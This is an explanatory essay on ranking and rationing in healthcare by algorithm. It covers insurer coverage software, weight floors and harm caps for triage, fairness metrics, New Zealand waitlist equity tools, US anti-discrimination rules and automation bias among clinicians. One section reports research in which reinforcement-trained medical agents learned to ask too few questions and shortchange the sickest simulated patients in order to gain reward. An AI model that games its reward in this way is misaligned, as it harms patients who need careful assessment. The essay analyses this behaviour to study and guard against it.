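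The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017. The following year, a county judge struck down the rule behind it because the state had not given the public proper notice, and barred its use until the state adopted it lawfully. The state could therefore have brought back the same formula after a proper consultation. A federal court in Idaho had ruled on the substance of a similar system in 2016, holding that the state's formula for disability budgets was so unreliable that using it violated the constitutional right to due process.

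Australia has since adopted this kind of scoring nationally. Its Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for older people's care at eight main budget levels. An assessor enters information about the person into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm uses it to assign a level. At launch, assessors could not override a level they thought was wrong, and the person had to ask for a review. The government also plans to calculate budgets for its disability insurance scheme from a standard assessment of each person's support needs.

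A reasonable argument for limiting overrides is that two people with the same needs should get the same budget, even if one has a more generous assessor or a more persuasive family. But a questionnaire can't cover everything. If it has no question about whether a person's partner is about to go into hospital, that fact doesn't affect the budget, and an assessor who knows about it can't add it.

### New rules for coverage decisions

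Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical need by the individual patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare said in February 2024 guidance that a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay, but must reassess the patient before ending the stay and may not rely on the prediction alone. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the agency also reminded insurers that they must cover the same basic care as traditional Medicare.

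Under these rules, the patient in the earlier example who needs 28 days should not lose coverage on day 17 merely because similar patients had left by then. But a reviewer could still look at the patient's file, defer to the forecast and write down an individual reason. The subcommittee's staff worried about this and recommended stronger rules to stop predictions from unduly influencing reviewers.

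California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical need. Software that helps with these decisions must consider the patient's own medical history and cannot rely solely on group data. The law probably does little for patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, just as it overrode most of his family's claims.

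Medicare has started its own trial of AI-assisted prior approval. The WISeR model began in January 2026 in six states and covers selected services in traditional Medicare that the agency considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Private companies use AI to help review the requests, but only a clinician can refuse one. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. If that share were 10%, refusing a $5,000 procedure could earn a company $500, while approving it would earn nothing. Payment also depends on the quality of the reviews, but companies still have a financial incentive to refuse. Savings alone could not show that the trial is working, because a refusal saves the same amount whether or not the patient needed the treatment.

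### Care robots

A robot in a care home would have to ration its time. Suppose a robot looks after two residents and goes to whoever has been waiting longest since pressing the call button. If one resident presses it ten times a day and the other, who has dementia, never does, the robot will never visit the second resident, even though its records will show that it answered every call.

Liu and colleagues tested software that sets its own priorities, but only in simulated grid worlds, without real robots or residents. To learn how a real robot divides its time, researchers could compare the minutes each resident receives with a nurse's independent judgement of what that person needs. The comparison would have to include residents who never call.

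## Which constraints keep an urgent patient from being ranked too low?

A hospital that doesn't fully trust its software's weights can set a minimum weight on safety, cap the average amount of harm, require urgent patients to go first, or block dangerous actions outright. These constraints run from least to most strict, and they fail in different ways.

### A minimum weight on safety

Liu and colleagues propose a floor for software that sets its own weights:

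weight on safety ≥ η(s).

Here s is the situation and η(s) is the lowest weight allowed in it. A hospital might choose 0.3 for a quiet afternoon and 0.5 when several unstable patients are waiting. The software can still adjust the weight above that minimum.

In the three-patient example, C got the bed under the throughput-led weights, although A was the most urgent. Suppose the hospital raises the weight on urgency and keeps the weights on benefit and throughput at a ratio of 5 to 8. A overtakes C at an urgency weight of 0.424 and B at 0.464, so a minimum urgency weight of 0.464 puts A first.

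If D replaces A, the most urgent patient is again ranked last. D is just as urgent as A (0.9) but would benefit less (0.1) and would occupy the bed for a long time (0 for throughput). With the urgency weight at 0.464, B scores 0.57, C 0.53 and D 0.44. The floor would have to rise to 0.6 to put D first.

It is possible to work out a floor that protects everyone. If all scores run from 0 to 1, the worst case is an urgent patient who scores 0 on everything else and a rival who scores 1. The urgent patient then goes first only if

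floor > 1 ÷ (1 + gap in urgency).

The floor must be above 0.71 for a gap of 0.4, as between D and B. It must be above 0.91 for a gap of 0.1, which leaves almost no weight for anything else. A floor of 0.5 or less guarantees nothing, because the gap can't be larger than 1. A hospital that derives its floor from past cases is therefore only certain to protect patients who resemble those cases.

Like any weight, the floor depends on the scale. If a programmer records urgency from 0 to 0.5, A needs a floor of 0.634 rather than 0.464.

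Adjusting the weights can't correct some errors. Liu and colleagues prove that if their controller takes the same action in a given situation under every set of weights, the network that chooses the weights can't change that action. If that action is unsafe, raising the weight on safety won't prevent it. Raising the weight also doesn't help if the safety score measures the wrong thing.

### A cap on average harm

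A hospital could instead state how much harm it will tolerate. Researchers write this as a constrained Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which each action affects the situation that follows. Every action earns a reward for what the designer wants and a cost for the harm it does. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem:

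maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ limit.

In an emergency department, the reward might be the number of patients treated, with a limit of one missed emergency per 1,000 patients. Clinicians will find it easier to argue about that limit than about a weight of 0.464.

Inside the software, however, the limit usually turns back into a weight. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the typical method is to maximise

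reward − λ × (cost − limit),

where λ is a price on harm that can't fall below zero. Training raises the price while the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. The hospital doesn't have to guess the right weight, because training searches for it.

But when the software is comfortably within the limit on missed emergencies, the penalty for each one can fall to zero, so the software gains nothing by catching one more. If missing a few emergencies saves time, the reward favours missing as many as the limit allows. A designer can avoid this by also counting missed emergencies in the reward, but must then decide again how much weight to give them.

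An average can also hide who is harmed. A limit of one missed emergency per 1,000 patients allows ten among 10,000, and all ten may come from a group of 500 people, such as those who speak little English. The software would still meet its overall limit, even though that group's rate is 2%, twenty times the limit, and the other 9,500 patients have no missed emergencies. Separate limits for each group would prevent this, but they raise other problems.

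Harm can also cluster in time. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the standard formulation limits only mean harm. A department that sees 1,000 patients a month could miss one emergency every month for ten months, or none for nine months and ten in the last. Both records average one missed emergency a month, so both meet the same limit. Zhao's review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), warns that limits on expected harm may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that clinicians may need guardrails on individual actions.

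Missed emergencies are also hard to limit in practice, because the hospital has to count them first, and a patient who is sent home and dies elsewhere may never appear in its records. Software trained on those records will underestimate the harm of sending people home.

Setting the limit to zero would remove the allowance for harm. Because harm can't be negative, its average is zero only if it never happens. *SB-TRPO* (2025) takes this approach and contrasts it with most earlier work, which allows some harm. The method assumes training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, where unsafe actions hurt nobody.

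A zero limit makes sense for a robot that must never hit a wall, but not for triage, where almost every patient has some chance of being an emergency. The only sure way to miss no emergencies is to treat every patient as one, which would put the urgent patients back in a queue with everybody else.

### Urgent patients go first

A hard rule avoids averages by applying to every patient. For example:

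anyone with urgency of 0.8 or more goes ahead of anyone below 0.8, whatever their other scores.

A and D then rank ahead of B and C, and nobody has to tune a floor. No improvement in bed turnover can move B or C ahead of them.

Zhao argues that hard clinical exclusions should not exist only as large penalties, because optimisation can accept a penalty in exchange for enough reward elsewhere. Suppose the software loses 100 points for a missed emergency and gains 1 point for each routine patient seen. Delaying someone with a 10% chance of an emergency loses 10 points on average, so the software will do it to see eleven more routine patients.

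The hard rule doesn't determine who gets the bed when A and D both qualify and only one bed is available. If the hospital then uses the weighted total, A ranks first because of benefit and throughput. The disputed weights would therefore determine which of the two sickest patients gets the bed, a decision in which a mistake would do the most harm.

A strict order of objectives would settle more of these cases. The software ranks patients by urgency first, uses benefit to break ties, and uses throughput if they also tie on benefit. But then a patient with an urgency score of 0.91 ranks above one at 0.90 who would benefit far more, and few urgency scores are accurate to the second decimal place. Sorting patients into broad urgency levels, as emergency departments do, makes the ranking less sensitive to small errors but brings back the ties. A hospital has to choose how much of the order to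 leave to measurement error and how much to some other rule.

A threshold also gives staff a reason to overstate urgency. A nurse whose patient scores 0.78 knows that the patient will wait behind everyone at 0.8, including people who are hardly any sicker. Raising the score by 0.02 would add only 0.01 to the patient's total under the urgency-led weights, but under the hard rule it moves the patient past the whole lower group. If ten of 100 waiting patients qualify and staff raise another 20 above the threshold, two-thirds of the people in the fast queue don't belong there, and the rule no longer protects the ten even though it still works as written. The incentive follows from the rule, but only data could show how often staff would act on it.

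Hard limits are easier to accept when a clinician is choosing between treatments for one patient rather than between patients. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from brachytherapy, which treats cervical cancer with radiation from inside the body. The clinician wants the dose to cover as much of the tumour as possible and to spare nearby organs.

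| | Target | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tumour covered | above 95% | above 90% |
| Dose to the bladder (centigrays) | below 513 | below 601 |

If every plan that covers 95% of the tumour gives the bladder close to 601, the clinician can relax the coverage target to 92% and still keep to the hard limits. Sometimes no plan satisfies both hard limits, and one of them has to be relaxed. A triage rule that every emergency must see a doctor within ten minutes fails in the same way when four emergencies arrive and two doctors are free.

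The software also treats "hard" limits flexibly. It takes each limit the clinician enters as a noisy indication of the true limit, and updates its estimate as the clinician makes changes. It also searches beyond the stated limits in case the clinician has overlooked a better plan. This search is reasonable when a clinician makes the final choice, because it shows what benefit the patient loses because of a limit, but it would be a serious weakness in software that acts alone.

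### Blocked actions and a tested fallback

The strictest option is to take choices away from the software. Liu and colleagues suggest blocking certain actions in certain situations, which changes the controller's rule to

action = the allowed a that maximises w · Q(s, a, w).

They also suggest removing prohibited behaviours from the controller entirely. This gives a stronger guarantee than a weight floor, because the network that sets the weights can't cause a behaviour that no set of weights produces.

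A hospital might block the software from sending home anyone with chest pain until staff have done an ECG. But a list of blocked actions covers only what somebody thought of, and it is easy to overlook the harm of doing nothing. The software could still leave the patient at the bottom of the queue for six hours, which may be as harmful as sending them home.

A fallback complements blocking. When the software reaches a situation it has not learned to handle, it returns control to an already tested procedure, such as ordinary triage by a nurse.

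Both measures depend on recognising the dangerous state. If a patient's chest pain is recorded as "indigestion", the block on discharge never applies. Every constraint that relies on an urgency score has the same weakness. ChatGPT Health advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to get checked within a day or two, and a rule that emergencies go first can't help a patient the software hasn't classed as an emergency. In cases where the tool identified dangerous symptoms but still reassured the user, a block on reassurance could have worked.

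Making the detector more sensitive catches more of the patients whose condition the software can't handle, but it also gives staff more work, the same trade-off as in setting an alert threshold. If 20 of 1,000 patients are in such a condition, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest hands 67 patients to staff: 18 of the 20, plus 49 the software could have managed. It still misses two dangerous cases.

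Even a tested fallback isn't completely safe, since nurses also mistriage many patients. But if enough trained staff are there to run it, the hospital has a procedure whose errors it knows something about.

### Training agents to ask enough questions

Software can recognise an emergency only if it has the relevant facts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied how training affects whether a medical agent collects those facts. They used a small version of Google's MedGemma and three simulated tasks: reviewing repeat prescriptions, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and setting the dose of a blood thinner.

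The agent starts each case with incomplete information. It can ask about one finding at a time, and a simulator answers yes or no. When it stops asking, it chooses an action and receives

score = value of the action for that patient − 0.03 × number of questions.

Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the ideal strategy exactly. In the pain task, that strategy takes an average of 3.9 questions. They then trained agents in different ways and tested them all on 60 new cases with the same scoring.

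Training on final outcomes gives the agent one score for the whole conversation. Training with step-by-step credit adds a bonus for each question that reduces uncertainty about how ill the patient is. A third method trains asking and deciding separately. The table shows the results for the pain task at the end of training.

| Training | Average score, all cases | Average score, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
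|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Final outcomes only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Step-by-step credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

Training on final outcomes raised the average score but made the agent worse with the sickest patients. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the ideal strategy checks four findings, starts emergency treatment and scores 0.83. The outcome-trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient (six of 12 attempts), which scored 0.17.

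The ideal strategy maximises the same score and asks more than twice as many questions as the agent does, so the weights did not cause the shortcut. Murphy and Saenz attribute it to the way the agent learns. The agent can't tell from a single score at the end which question was useful, while dropping any question reliably saves 0.03. A hospital could therefore agree on exactly the right weights and still get an agent that asks too few questions.

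Step-by-step credit helped, but there is little evidence about the sickest patients. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, and the gap between 0.098 and 0.157 is based on those two cases and three training runs per method. The 35 moderate cases are more informative. At least one of 12 attempts came close to the ideal score in 38% of them with outcome-only training and in 67% with step-by-step credit. The agent still asked only about half as many questions as it should have.

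Training the two skills separately caused the opposite fault, with the agent asking too many questions, especially of patients with nothing seriously wrong. Partway through training it scored 0.248 on the high-risk cases, but the advantage had disappeared by the end, and Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that they chose that point by looking at the test cases.

The size of the bonus also affects how many questions the agent asks. In the blood thinner task, a useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 on the researchers' scale, so the bonus offsets the 0.03 penalty for asking only if its multiplier is at least 0.09. With a multiplier of 0.03, the agent asked 1.2 questions per case. With 0.1 it asked 2.7, close to the ideal 2.8, and with 0.2 it asked 4.1. The agent that asked 2.7 questions still scored slightly lower overall than the one that asked 1.2, because even the ideal strategy beats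 the best fixed dose by only 0.075 in this task.

After learning from examples of careful reviews, the agent in the prescription task asked 2.8 questions per case and scored 0.195 on high-risk patients. Further training on outcomes raised its overall score from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered its high-risk score to 0.032. Training with step-by-step credit barely helped, with a high-risk score of 0.043. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the figures come from single training runs with seven high-risk cases, but both kinds of further training cut the number of questions by more than 40%.

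Murphy and Saenz also tried to repair an agent whose examples had included too few emergencies. On 200 new cases it scored 0.337 overall but −0.285 on the 14 high-risk ones, a failure not visible in the overall score. Giving the agent credit step by step raised the high-risk score to 0.092, but the share of high-risk patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts was close to ideal fell from 100% to 14%.

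That 100% does not show that a single attempt is likely to be good, and a real patient gets only one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being good, at least one of 12 will be good 93% of the time. When the examples contained no emergencies, the agent never chose emergency treatment, so there was no good behaviour for a reward to strengthen.

Step-by-step credit is still a reward, and an agent can forgo it to avoid asking more questions. Blocking any final decision until the agent has checked a list of danger signs would make the one-question shortcut impossible, but people with minor problems would have to answer extra questions. Murphy and Saenz did not test such a block, although they suggest fixed checks for drug interactions and for a minimum amount of information. Adding the block to the same three tasks would be an easy and useful experiment.

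### What has been tried on patients

Emergency departments have long treated patients in a strict order of priority, with nurses rather than software assigning the levels. Putting the top level first does not help critically ill patients whom triage fails to recognise. The before-and-after comparison of the intensive care unit that switched to admitting by priority is only weak evidence for such a rule.

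Chen and colleagues tested their planning software with three real patients' cases, simulations, and a study in which people chose magazine covers. They wanted to know whether the software helps someone reach a good choice efficiently and feel confident in it. A clinical trial would be needed to find out whether patients do better.

The weight floor is at a much earlier stage. Liu and colleagues propose it, along with blocked actions and a fallback, but tested none of them, even in their grid worlds. Murphy and Saenz used only simulated patients, who always answer correctly and completely.

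Zhao cites general methods for capping average harm but no trial in which such a cap governed patients' care. The review finds that acute care studies mostly use data from one or two intensive care databases and compare estimated results. Studies of health apps more often randomise people, but they tend to measure short-term behaviour, such as whether someone responds to a message, rather than long-term health.

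Zhao recommends introducing the software in stages, from simulation to a silent trial, in which it runs alongside normal care without affecting it, and then to controlled use. A silent trial of a weight floor would let the hospital count how often the floor changes the order and ask clinicians whether each change was right. The hospital would also need to add invented patients like D, because a floor of 0.464 could appear to work for months if no such patient arrived.

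## Can equal treatment be written as a rule?

A separate limit on missed emergencies for each group would stop a hospital from meeting its overall limit at one group's expense. But the hospital first has to decide what should be equal between the groups. At least three answers are reasonable, and software can rarely satisfy them all.

Suppose 100 patients arrive from the east of a city and 100 from the west, and software selects some of them to see a doctor immediately. P(selected | east) is the probability that a patient from the east is selected.

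- Equal selection rates: the software selects the same share of each group, so P(selected | east) = P(selected | west).
- Equal detection: it selects the same share of the patients who really are urgent, so P(selected | urgent, east) = P(selected | urgent, west).
- Equal meaning: a given score goes with the same risk in both groups, so P(urgent | score s, east) = P(urgent | score s, west) for every score s.

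In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) call equal selection rates "demographic parity" and equal detection "equal opportunity". Chakradeo and colleagues call equal meaning "equal calibration".

In this invented example, the score takes only two values, and both are accurate in both groups.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
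| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Urgent patients | 40 | 20 |
| Patients who score 0.6 | 60, of whom 36 are urgent | 20, of whom 12 are urgent |
| Patients who score 0.1 | 40, of whom 4 are urgent | 80, of whom 8 are urgent |

If the software selects everyone who scores 0.6, it finds 90% of the urgent patients from the east but only 60% of those from the west. It selects 60% of all eastern patients and 20% of all western ones. So the score meets the rule of equal meaning but breaks the other two.

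The hospital could share out the same 80 places differently. The figures for urgent patients found are averages.

| Rule | Places, east and west | Urgent patients found, east | Urgent patients found, west | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 60 and 20 | 36 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 48 |
| Equal detection | 45 and 35 | 27 (67.5%) | 13.5 (67.5%) | 40.5 |
| Equal selection rates | 40 and 40 | 24 (60%) | 14 (70%) | 38 |

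If the software must select eastern and western patients at equal rates, ten urgent patients lose their places, because it turns away eastern patients with a 60% risk to make room for western patients with a 10% risk.

They have the practical advantage that a hospital can check them without knowing whose case was really urgent. Equal detection and equal meaning depend on records of need, which can mislead, as past costs did in the US care-management programmes.

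### Why the conflict is general

The example is not a special case. In any group,

share selected × share of those selected who are urgent = share who are urgent × share of urgent patients selected,

because both sides count the urgent patients whom the software selects. For the east, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4 × 0.9, and for the west, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2 × 0.6. If the selection rate, the detection rate and the meaning of being selected were the same in both groups, the share of urgent patients would have to be the same too. Even perfect software can't escape this, since it would select 40 patients from the east and 20 from the west.

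A hospital might therefore drop equal selection rates and make a weaker demand, that the score be calibrated and have the same average in both groups for urgent patients, u, and for non-urgent patients, v. In the example, urgent patients average 0.55 in the east and 0.40 in the west, and non-urgent patients average 0.30 and 0.15.

No adjustment can close both gaps while the score stays calibrated. Let b be the share of a group that is urgent. A calibrated score averages b across the group, so

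b × u + (1 − b) × v = b, which gives b ÷ (1 − b) = v ÷ (1 − u).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so b must be the same too, unless the score gives every urgent patient 1 and everyone else 0. A calibrated score can therefore treat urgent patients alike and non-urgent patients alike across groups only if the groups have equal shares of urgent patients or the prediction is perfect.

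The result still allows a calibrated score if equal detection is the only other requirement. The hospital can meet both by using a different threshold for each group, as long as it is willing to let a patient's group affect the decision.

It also means that a gap in detection does not prove that a model is faulty. Alu and colleagues created 1,000 artificial patient records in which men were less likely than equally sick women to return to hospital within 30 days. They trained two models to predict who would return and treated gaps in detection between the sexes as bias. The gap was 25.6 percentage points for a simple, readable model and 5.5 for a more complex one, and they concluded, correctly, that readable models are not necessarily fairer. But the difference between men and women was real in these records, so an accurate model should give men lower scores, and at least part of the gap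 follows from that. The complex model was also less accurate (70% against 75%).

Applying the same rule to everyone can also lead to unequal detection. According to US research cited by Chakradeo and colleagues, Black women would have to start breast cancer screening ten years earlier than White women to reach similar detection rates.

### Levelling down

The quickest way to equalise detection in the example is to select 40 eastern patients instead of 60. The software then finds 60% of urgent patients in both groups, but it misses 12 more urgent patients from the east. If the hospital leaves the freed places empty, nobody from the west gains anything, and the change is what philosophers call levelling down.

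Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* that fairness methods often worsen performance for the groups a model served well instead of improving it for the others. Studies can report this as a success because the gap between groups shrinks either way. In the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, 85% of studies reported that their method had reduced bias, and all of them measured this by comparing groups.

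Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose reporting how much good a model does in each group, which they call subgroup net benefit. They tried it on a model that selects people for a diabetes prevention programme and on one that selects people for lung cancer scans. The standard formula subtracts false alarms from caught cases at the rate that the alert threshold, t, implies:

net benefit = (urgent patients found ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t).

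Here n is the number of patients in the group. With a threshold of 20%, four false alarms cancel out one urgent patient found. For the east, that gives 0.36 − 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.30, which is as good as finding 30 urgent patients in every 100 with no false alarms.

| | Selected | Urgent found | False alarms | Net benefit per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, at present | 60 | 36 | 24 | 30 |
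| East, cut to 60% detection | 40 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| West, at present | 20 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| West, raised to 90% detection | 80 | 18 | 62 | 2.5 |

Equalising detection between east and west, whether by levelling down or levelling up, leaves one group worse off and the other no better off. Levelling down takes away a third of the east's benefit. Levelling up harms the west, because to find six more urgent patients there, the software has to select 60 more people with a 10% risk, and at this threshold the extra false alarms do more harm than finding the six patients does good.

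Requiring equal net benefit would bring the problem back, because the west has only 20 urgent patients and its net benefit can't exceed 20 even with perfect predictions. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues argue that a model narrows gaps in health if it does more good for the groups whose health is worse, and they don't ask for equality. In the example, the group with worse health may well be the east.

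The measure still depends on a threshold somebody has to choose, and a hospital that uses the same threshold for both groups assumes that a missed emergency does equal harm in each. A patient who lives alone, far from a hospital, may be in more danger if sent home.

Better information sometimes removes the need to choose. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues mention tools that set the dose of a blood thinner from a patient's genes. Some worked well for people of European ancestry but missed important variants common among African Americans. Adding those variants should improve the dose for patients who carry them without making anyone else's worse.

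### New Zealand's waiting lists

A health service can also correct a known inequality directly, by giving extra points to the people it has served badly. Two parts of New Zealand's public health service used tools that did this for planned surgery. Māori and Pacific patients and people in poor or remote areas had been waiting longer than others, and the pandemic made this worse. Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024), by an independently chaired panel, describes how both tools worked.

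Clinicians first put each patient in a clinical priority category. The software then scored everyone on the list, and booking staff used the order to decide whom to call. In the Southern district, which introduced its tool in May 2023, the formula was

score = 0.4 × (days waited ÷ target days) + 0.3 × deprivation decile + 0 to 2 points for emergency visits or rural address + 1 point if Māori or Pacific.

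The deprivation decile describes the patient's neighbourhood and runs from 1 (least deprived) to 10. The target for a routine operation was 112 days. The developers described the weights as 40% for clinical priority and waiting time, 30% for deprivation, 20% for emergency visits or rurality and 10% for ethnicity.

The formula's effect is clearer in days of waiting than in those percentages. A routine patient gained only 1.3 points from a year of waiting, so being Māori or Pacific added the same number of points as 280 days on the list. Living in the most deprived decile of neighbourhoods rather than the least deprived added the same as 756 days. Someone from the least deprived decile who had waited a year would score 1.6, while someone from the most deprived decile who had just joined the list would score 3. In practice, use of the score was optional, and managers encouraged staff to use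 it to choose between routine patients who had waited a similar time.

The developers chose the weights largely by looking at the resulting lists. Their first version gave ethnicity a weight of 40%. They settled on 10%, which put two to three times as many Māori and Pacific patients in the top 700, because other values seemed to change that number too much.

Auckland's tool, which covered all its planned surgery from October 2022, added points for each day of waiting. Ethnicity affected both the starting score and the daily points, and had much more influence than deprivation. In general surgery, for example, patients in the third priority category began gaining points faster after 90 days if they were Māori or Pacific, and after 110 days otherwise.

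The designers intended that no patient would overtake someone in a higher clinical category who had waited equally long. The urology settings of December 2023 broke this rule, because after 145 to 160 days a Māori patient in the third category would pass some non-Māori, non-Pacific patients in the most urgent category. The panel noted that most patients in the most urgent category would have had a booking by then, so few people may have been affected. Sorting by category before counting any points would have prevented this, but it would also have prevented patients with very long waits from moving ahead of anyone in a higher category.

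Surgeons who spoke anonymously to the NZ Herald called the Auckland tool medically indefensible. They wanted to rank patients by how sick they were, how urgently they needed treatment and how long they had waited. Shane Reti, who later became health minister, agreed that only health need should count. But the tools mostly reordered patients whom clinicians had already judged to have similar needs, so the real dispute was about which of them should go first.

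Supporters replied that ethnicity provides information that deprivation doesn't. In the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Equity adjustor tool a step in the right direction*, the surgeon Maxine Ronald cites breast cancer research in which survival varied with area deprivation among non-Māori women but not among Māori women. This is a good reason to think that points for deprivation alone would miss some disadvantaged patients, but it doesn't show how many points ethnicity should get on a list for routine surgery.

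With a fixed number of operations, moving one patient up the list moves others down, so the College's statement in *College of Surgeons supports adding an equity lens to patient prioritisation* that the tool was "not a zero-sum game" is wrong about the list itself. The tool could still do more good than harm overall if the patients who moved up would have suffered more from waiting, but nobody measured that.

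New Zealand law allows measures that help groups disadvantaged by discrimination, provided they are rational and proportionate to the disadvantage. The panel concluded that such tools were legally and ethically justifiable, but found that neither team had based its points on data about how much longer each group waited. Without that data, it is hard to argue that 280 days was proportionate. The panel suggested using waiting-list records to estimate how much each factor delays surgery after accounting for the others, and repeating the analysis regularly. The weights would then reflect measured delays, though not how badly each group needs surgery.

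The panel could not tell whether the tools had reduced inequality, because hospitals had introduced several other measures at the same time. It found no evidence of harm, but this is only weak evidence of safety, because hospitals don't routinely record harm to people on waiting lists. It recommended that the districts with the tools keep using them while experts improved them.

Health New Zealand rejected that recommendation. According to RNZ's *Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists* (2024), it accepted the rest of the review but wanted "a fundamental relook". Southern and Northland, which had adopted Auckland's tool for two services, had already stopped using it, and Auckland returned to its earlier system. The panel was not asked to test that earlier system to the same standard, so there is no good evidence that the change made the lists fairer or less fair.

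### What US law forbids in a formula

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department (HHS) issued a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper tools as well as software, and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that it includes flowcharts used for triage.

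The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race or sex as an input and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. It doesn't prohibit such inputs. The clearest target is a formula that lowers a Black patient's priority, as the old kidney formula did. A language model that reads the patient's sex in the notes should also prompt a check, because audits have found skew in some of these models. A hospital could search properly and still miss a score based on past costs, because none of its inputs measures race, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

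A US hospital that copied the Southern formula would probably face a legal challenge over the point it adds for Māori or Pacific patients, or an American equivalent, because that point gives priority by race. The much larger allowance for deprivation would be legally safer, since income and neighbourhood are not protected characteristics.

The rule on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the 2024 regulations that dealt with gender identity, but not this section. The Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the remaining provisions stand. Enforcement is less certain. Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, and around that time the American College of Radiology warned that new policy priorities, a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions unclear.

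Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The federal regulation *Value assessment methods* (2024), 45 CFR 84.57, prohibits them from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny someone care or reduce their chance of getting it.

Suppose a treatment would give each of two patients ten more years of life, and one of them uses a wheelchair. If a formula counts each of the wheelchair user's years as 0.7 of a year, the treatment scores 7 for that patient and 10 for the other. A hospital that used those scores to decide whom to treat would break the rule. The rule's wording still allows a formula that counts every year in full, even if a disability means that one patient is expected to gain fewer years.

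The regulations that contain this section are being challenged. LeadingAge (2026), which represents non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that on 31 August the Justice Department joined five states in asking a Texas court to strike down provisions on serving disabled people in the community rather than in institutions. A separate HHS proposal concerns gender identity. Neither targets the section on valuing life, but the states' lawsuit originally sought to overturn the whole 2024 rule, including this section.

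Even if 84.57 survives, a formula can disadvantage disabled patients without discounting their lives. If a patient needs a longer stay because of a disability, a weight on bed turnover lowers their score. Other rules against disability discrimination might apply, but 84.57 covers only the value placed on living longer, which a turnover score doesn't include.

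## Does human oversight catch a wrong priority?

Hospitals and lawmakers usually rely on a person to catch the errors that rules and formulas miss. How many errors that person can catch depends on their place in the process.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Error they could notice | Error they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides, with the software's advice | The patient and the suggestion | A suggestion that doesn't fit the patient | A slight but regular push in one direction |
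| Approves each output | The output and a summary of the record | A missing or impossible fact | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Reviews exceptions | Only the flagged cases | A flagged case that needs a different decision | A patient whom the software confidently ranks low |
| Hears appeals | Only the people who object | A decision that ignored someone's circumstances | Harm to people who don't appeal |

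A triage nurse who sees a suggested urgency level has the most information for checking it, because the patient is in the room. A reviewer who must approve 200 outputs in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each and will mostly rely on the summary. Reviewing only exceptions saves staff time, but the software or its threshold then determines which cases the reviewer sees. Appeals happen after the decision, and most of the patients whom insurers refused a nursing-home place never appealed.

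### Why a wrong weight is hard to see

A nurse who counts a patient's pulse at 81 knows that a record of 18 is wrong. Examining a patient can't show in the same way that the software gives a factor the wrong weight. When the software puts patient C ahead of patient A because C will free the bed sooner, a reviewer can easily think of a day when that would be the right decision.

Suppose a hospital often has to choose between a sicker patient and one who would leave sooner. It wants the sicker patient to go first in 70% of the close calls, but its software gives turnover too much weight and puts the sicker patient first in only 50%. A nurse who sees ten close calls will typically see the sicker patient go first in about five. Even with the right weights, the nurse would see five or fewer about 15% of the time, so there is little reason to suspect a problem. Over 200 close calls, the sicker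 patient would go first about 100 times instead of about 140, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Those cases are spread over many nurses and shifts, so somebody has to combine them to detect the error.

Researchers testing oversight usually plant a wrong diagnosis or measurement so that they can score the answers. Those errors are easier to catch than a wrong weighting, so the results below probably overstate how well people catch wrong priorities.

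### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

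Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. This error is closer to a wrong weight than most planted errors are, because it appears as a pattern across patients. But each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice it.

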